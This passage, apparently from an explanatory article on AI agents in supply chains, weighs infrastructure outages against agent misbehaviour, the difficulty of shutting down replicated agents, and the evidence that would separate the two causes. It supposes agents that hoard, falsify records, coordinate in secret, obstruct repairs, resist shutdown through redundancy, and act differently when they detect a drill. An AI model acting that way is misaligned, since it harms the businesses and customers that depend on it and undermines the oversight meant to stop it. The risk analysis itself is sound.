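A tested manual fallback is the only measure that clearly helps in all three cases. In the worked example, halving the chance of infrastructure failure would cut the risk of collapse by 43%, and so would halving the chance of agent misbehaviour. A fallback that halved the chance of collapse, whatever had gone wrong, would cut the overall risk by 50%. Nobody knows whether a real fallback would work that well, and paying trained people to stand by is expensive. But on these figures, even someone who is certain which failure will come first has a reason to spend money on recovery.

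Having several suppliers or models may offer less protection than it appears to. Experts quoted by Daily Sabah after the November outages warned that backups and alternative suppliers may have the same underlying weakness. Anthropic's chip suppliers had this problem, as did Wang and Saxena's trading models.

### When one protection weakens another

Backup systems that keep AI running can also make it harder to stop. Suppose a wholesaler runs three copies of its ordering agent in separate places, and each is down 1% of the time. If those failures are independent, all three are down at once only one-millionth of the time. If the agent starts hoarding, the firm has to stop all three copies. If each stop order independently has a 1% chance of failing, the chance that at least one copy keeps running is 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%, compared with 1% for a single copy. The backup system might also treat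 the shutdown as an outage and start a fourth copy.

Engineers could reduce this conflict by making the backup system distinguish a deliberate stop from a breakdown, and by sending every stop order to all copies. But a command that stops every copy is a single point of failure. A hacker or a tired employee could issue it and cause the outage that the backups are meant to prevent. Requiring two people to approve the command would reduce this risk, but it would also slow the response to an agent that was doing harm.

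Software updates involve a similar choice. Saman Zonouz, a security researcher at Georgia Tech, recommends releasing updates in stages and having tested ways to reverse them, according to Daily Sabah. In the same article, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, warns that AI is finding software weaknesses quickly, which increases the pressure to fix them before attackers strike. A company that tests a fix for a month protects its customers against a faulty update but leaves them open to attack in the meantime.

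Manual fallbacks also create a security risk. Staff who can take over from an agent need powerful permissions of their own, and Binance's attackers got in by deceiving staff. A wholesaler could keep its planners' emergency permissions switched off until a drill or a real failure.

### Evidence that should change a reader's mind

The risk of collapse depends heavily on how dangerous the two failures are together, and we are unlikely to learn that in time by waiting for a collapse. In the worked example, the chance of at least one collapse in ten years is about 6.6%, and the chance of even one year in which both failures happen is about 9.6%. Most of the evidence will therefore have to come from smaller events.

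The case for the infrastructure account would be stronger if a long loss of computing capacity caused shortages of food or medicine while the remaining AI agents behaved as intended. It would also be stronger if agents ran warehouses and payment systems with broad permissions for several years and rarely did serious harm, especially if outside testers could check the records.

Severe incidents in systems with properly configured permissions, networks and safeguards would be clearer evidence of misaligned AI than Anthropic's incidents were. Agents that coordinated in secret or obstructed repairs would be stronger evidence. Timing could also help. If a hospital's AI service repeatedly failed just when both of its backups were down, an AI system or a person was probably choosing the moment, and investigators would still have to work out which.

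Researchers could test whether the causes make each other worse by comparing the delay from each alone with the delay from both together. Suppose an outage alone delays deliveries by two days and hoarding agents alone delay them by three. If the two together cause a five-day delay, there is little sign of interaction. A 20-day delay would be strong evidence of it.

Changes in each cause's share of incidents are easy to misread. Suppose a country has ten infrastructure incidents and ten agent incidents a year, and better equipment halves the infrastructure incidents. Agents' share rises from 50% to 67%, although they are no more dangerous than before. Similarly, Sienicki and Sienicki point out that if a safeguard prevents mostly the milder disasters, a larger share of the remaining ones will be hard to recover from, even though the total risk has fallen.

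Firms could also run drills that stage both failures at once, cutting off a supplier while a test agent falsifies the stock records. This would measure how well staff cope with the combination, but it would reveal less about how real agents behave in an emergency, because an agent that recognised the drill might behave differently.
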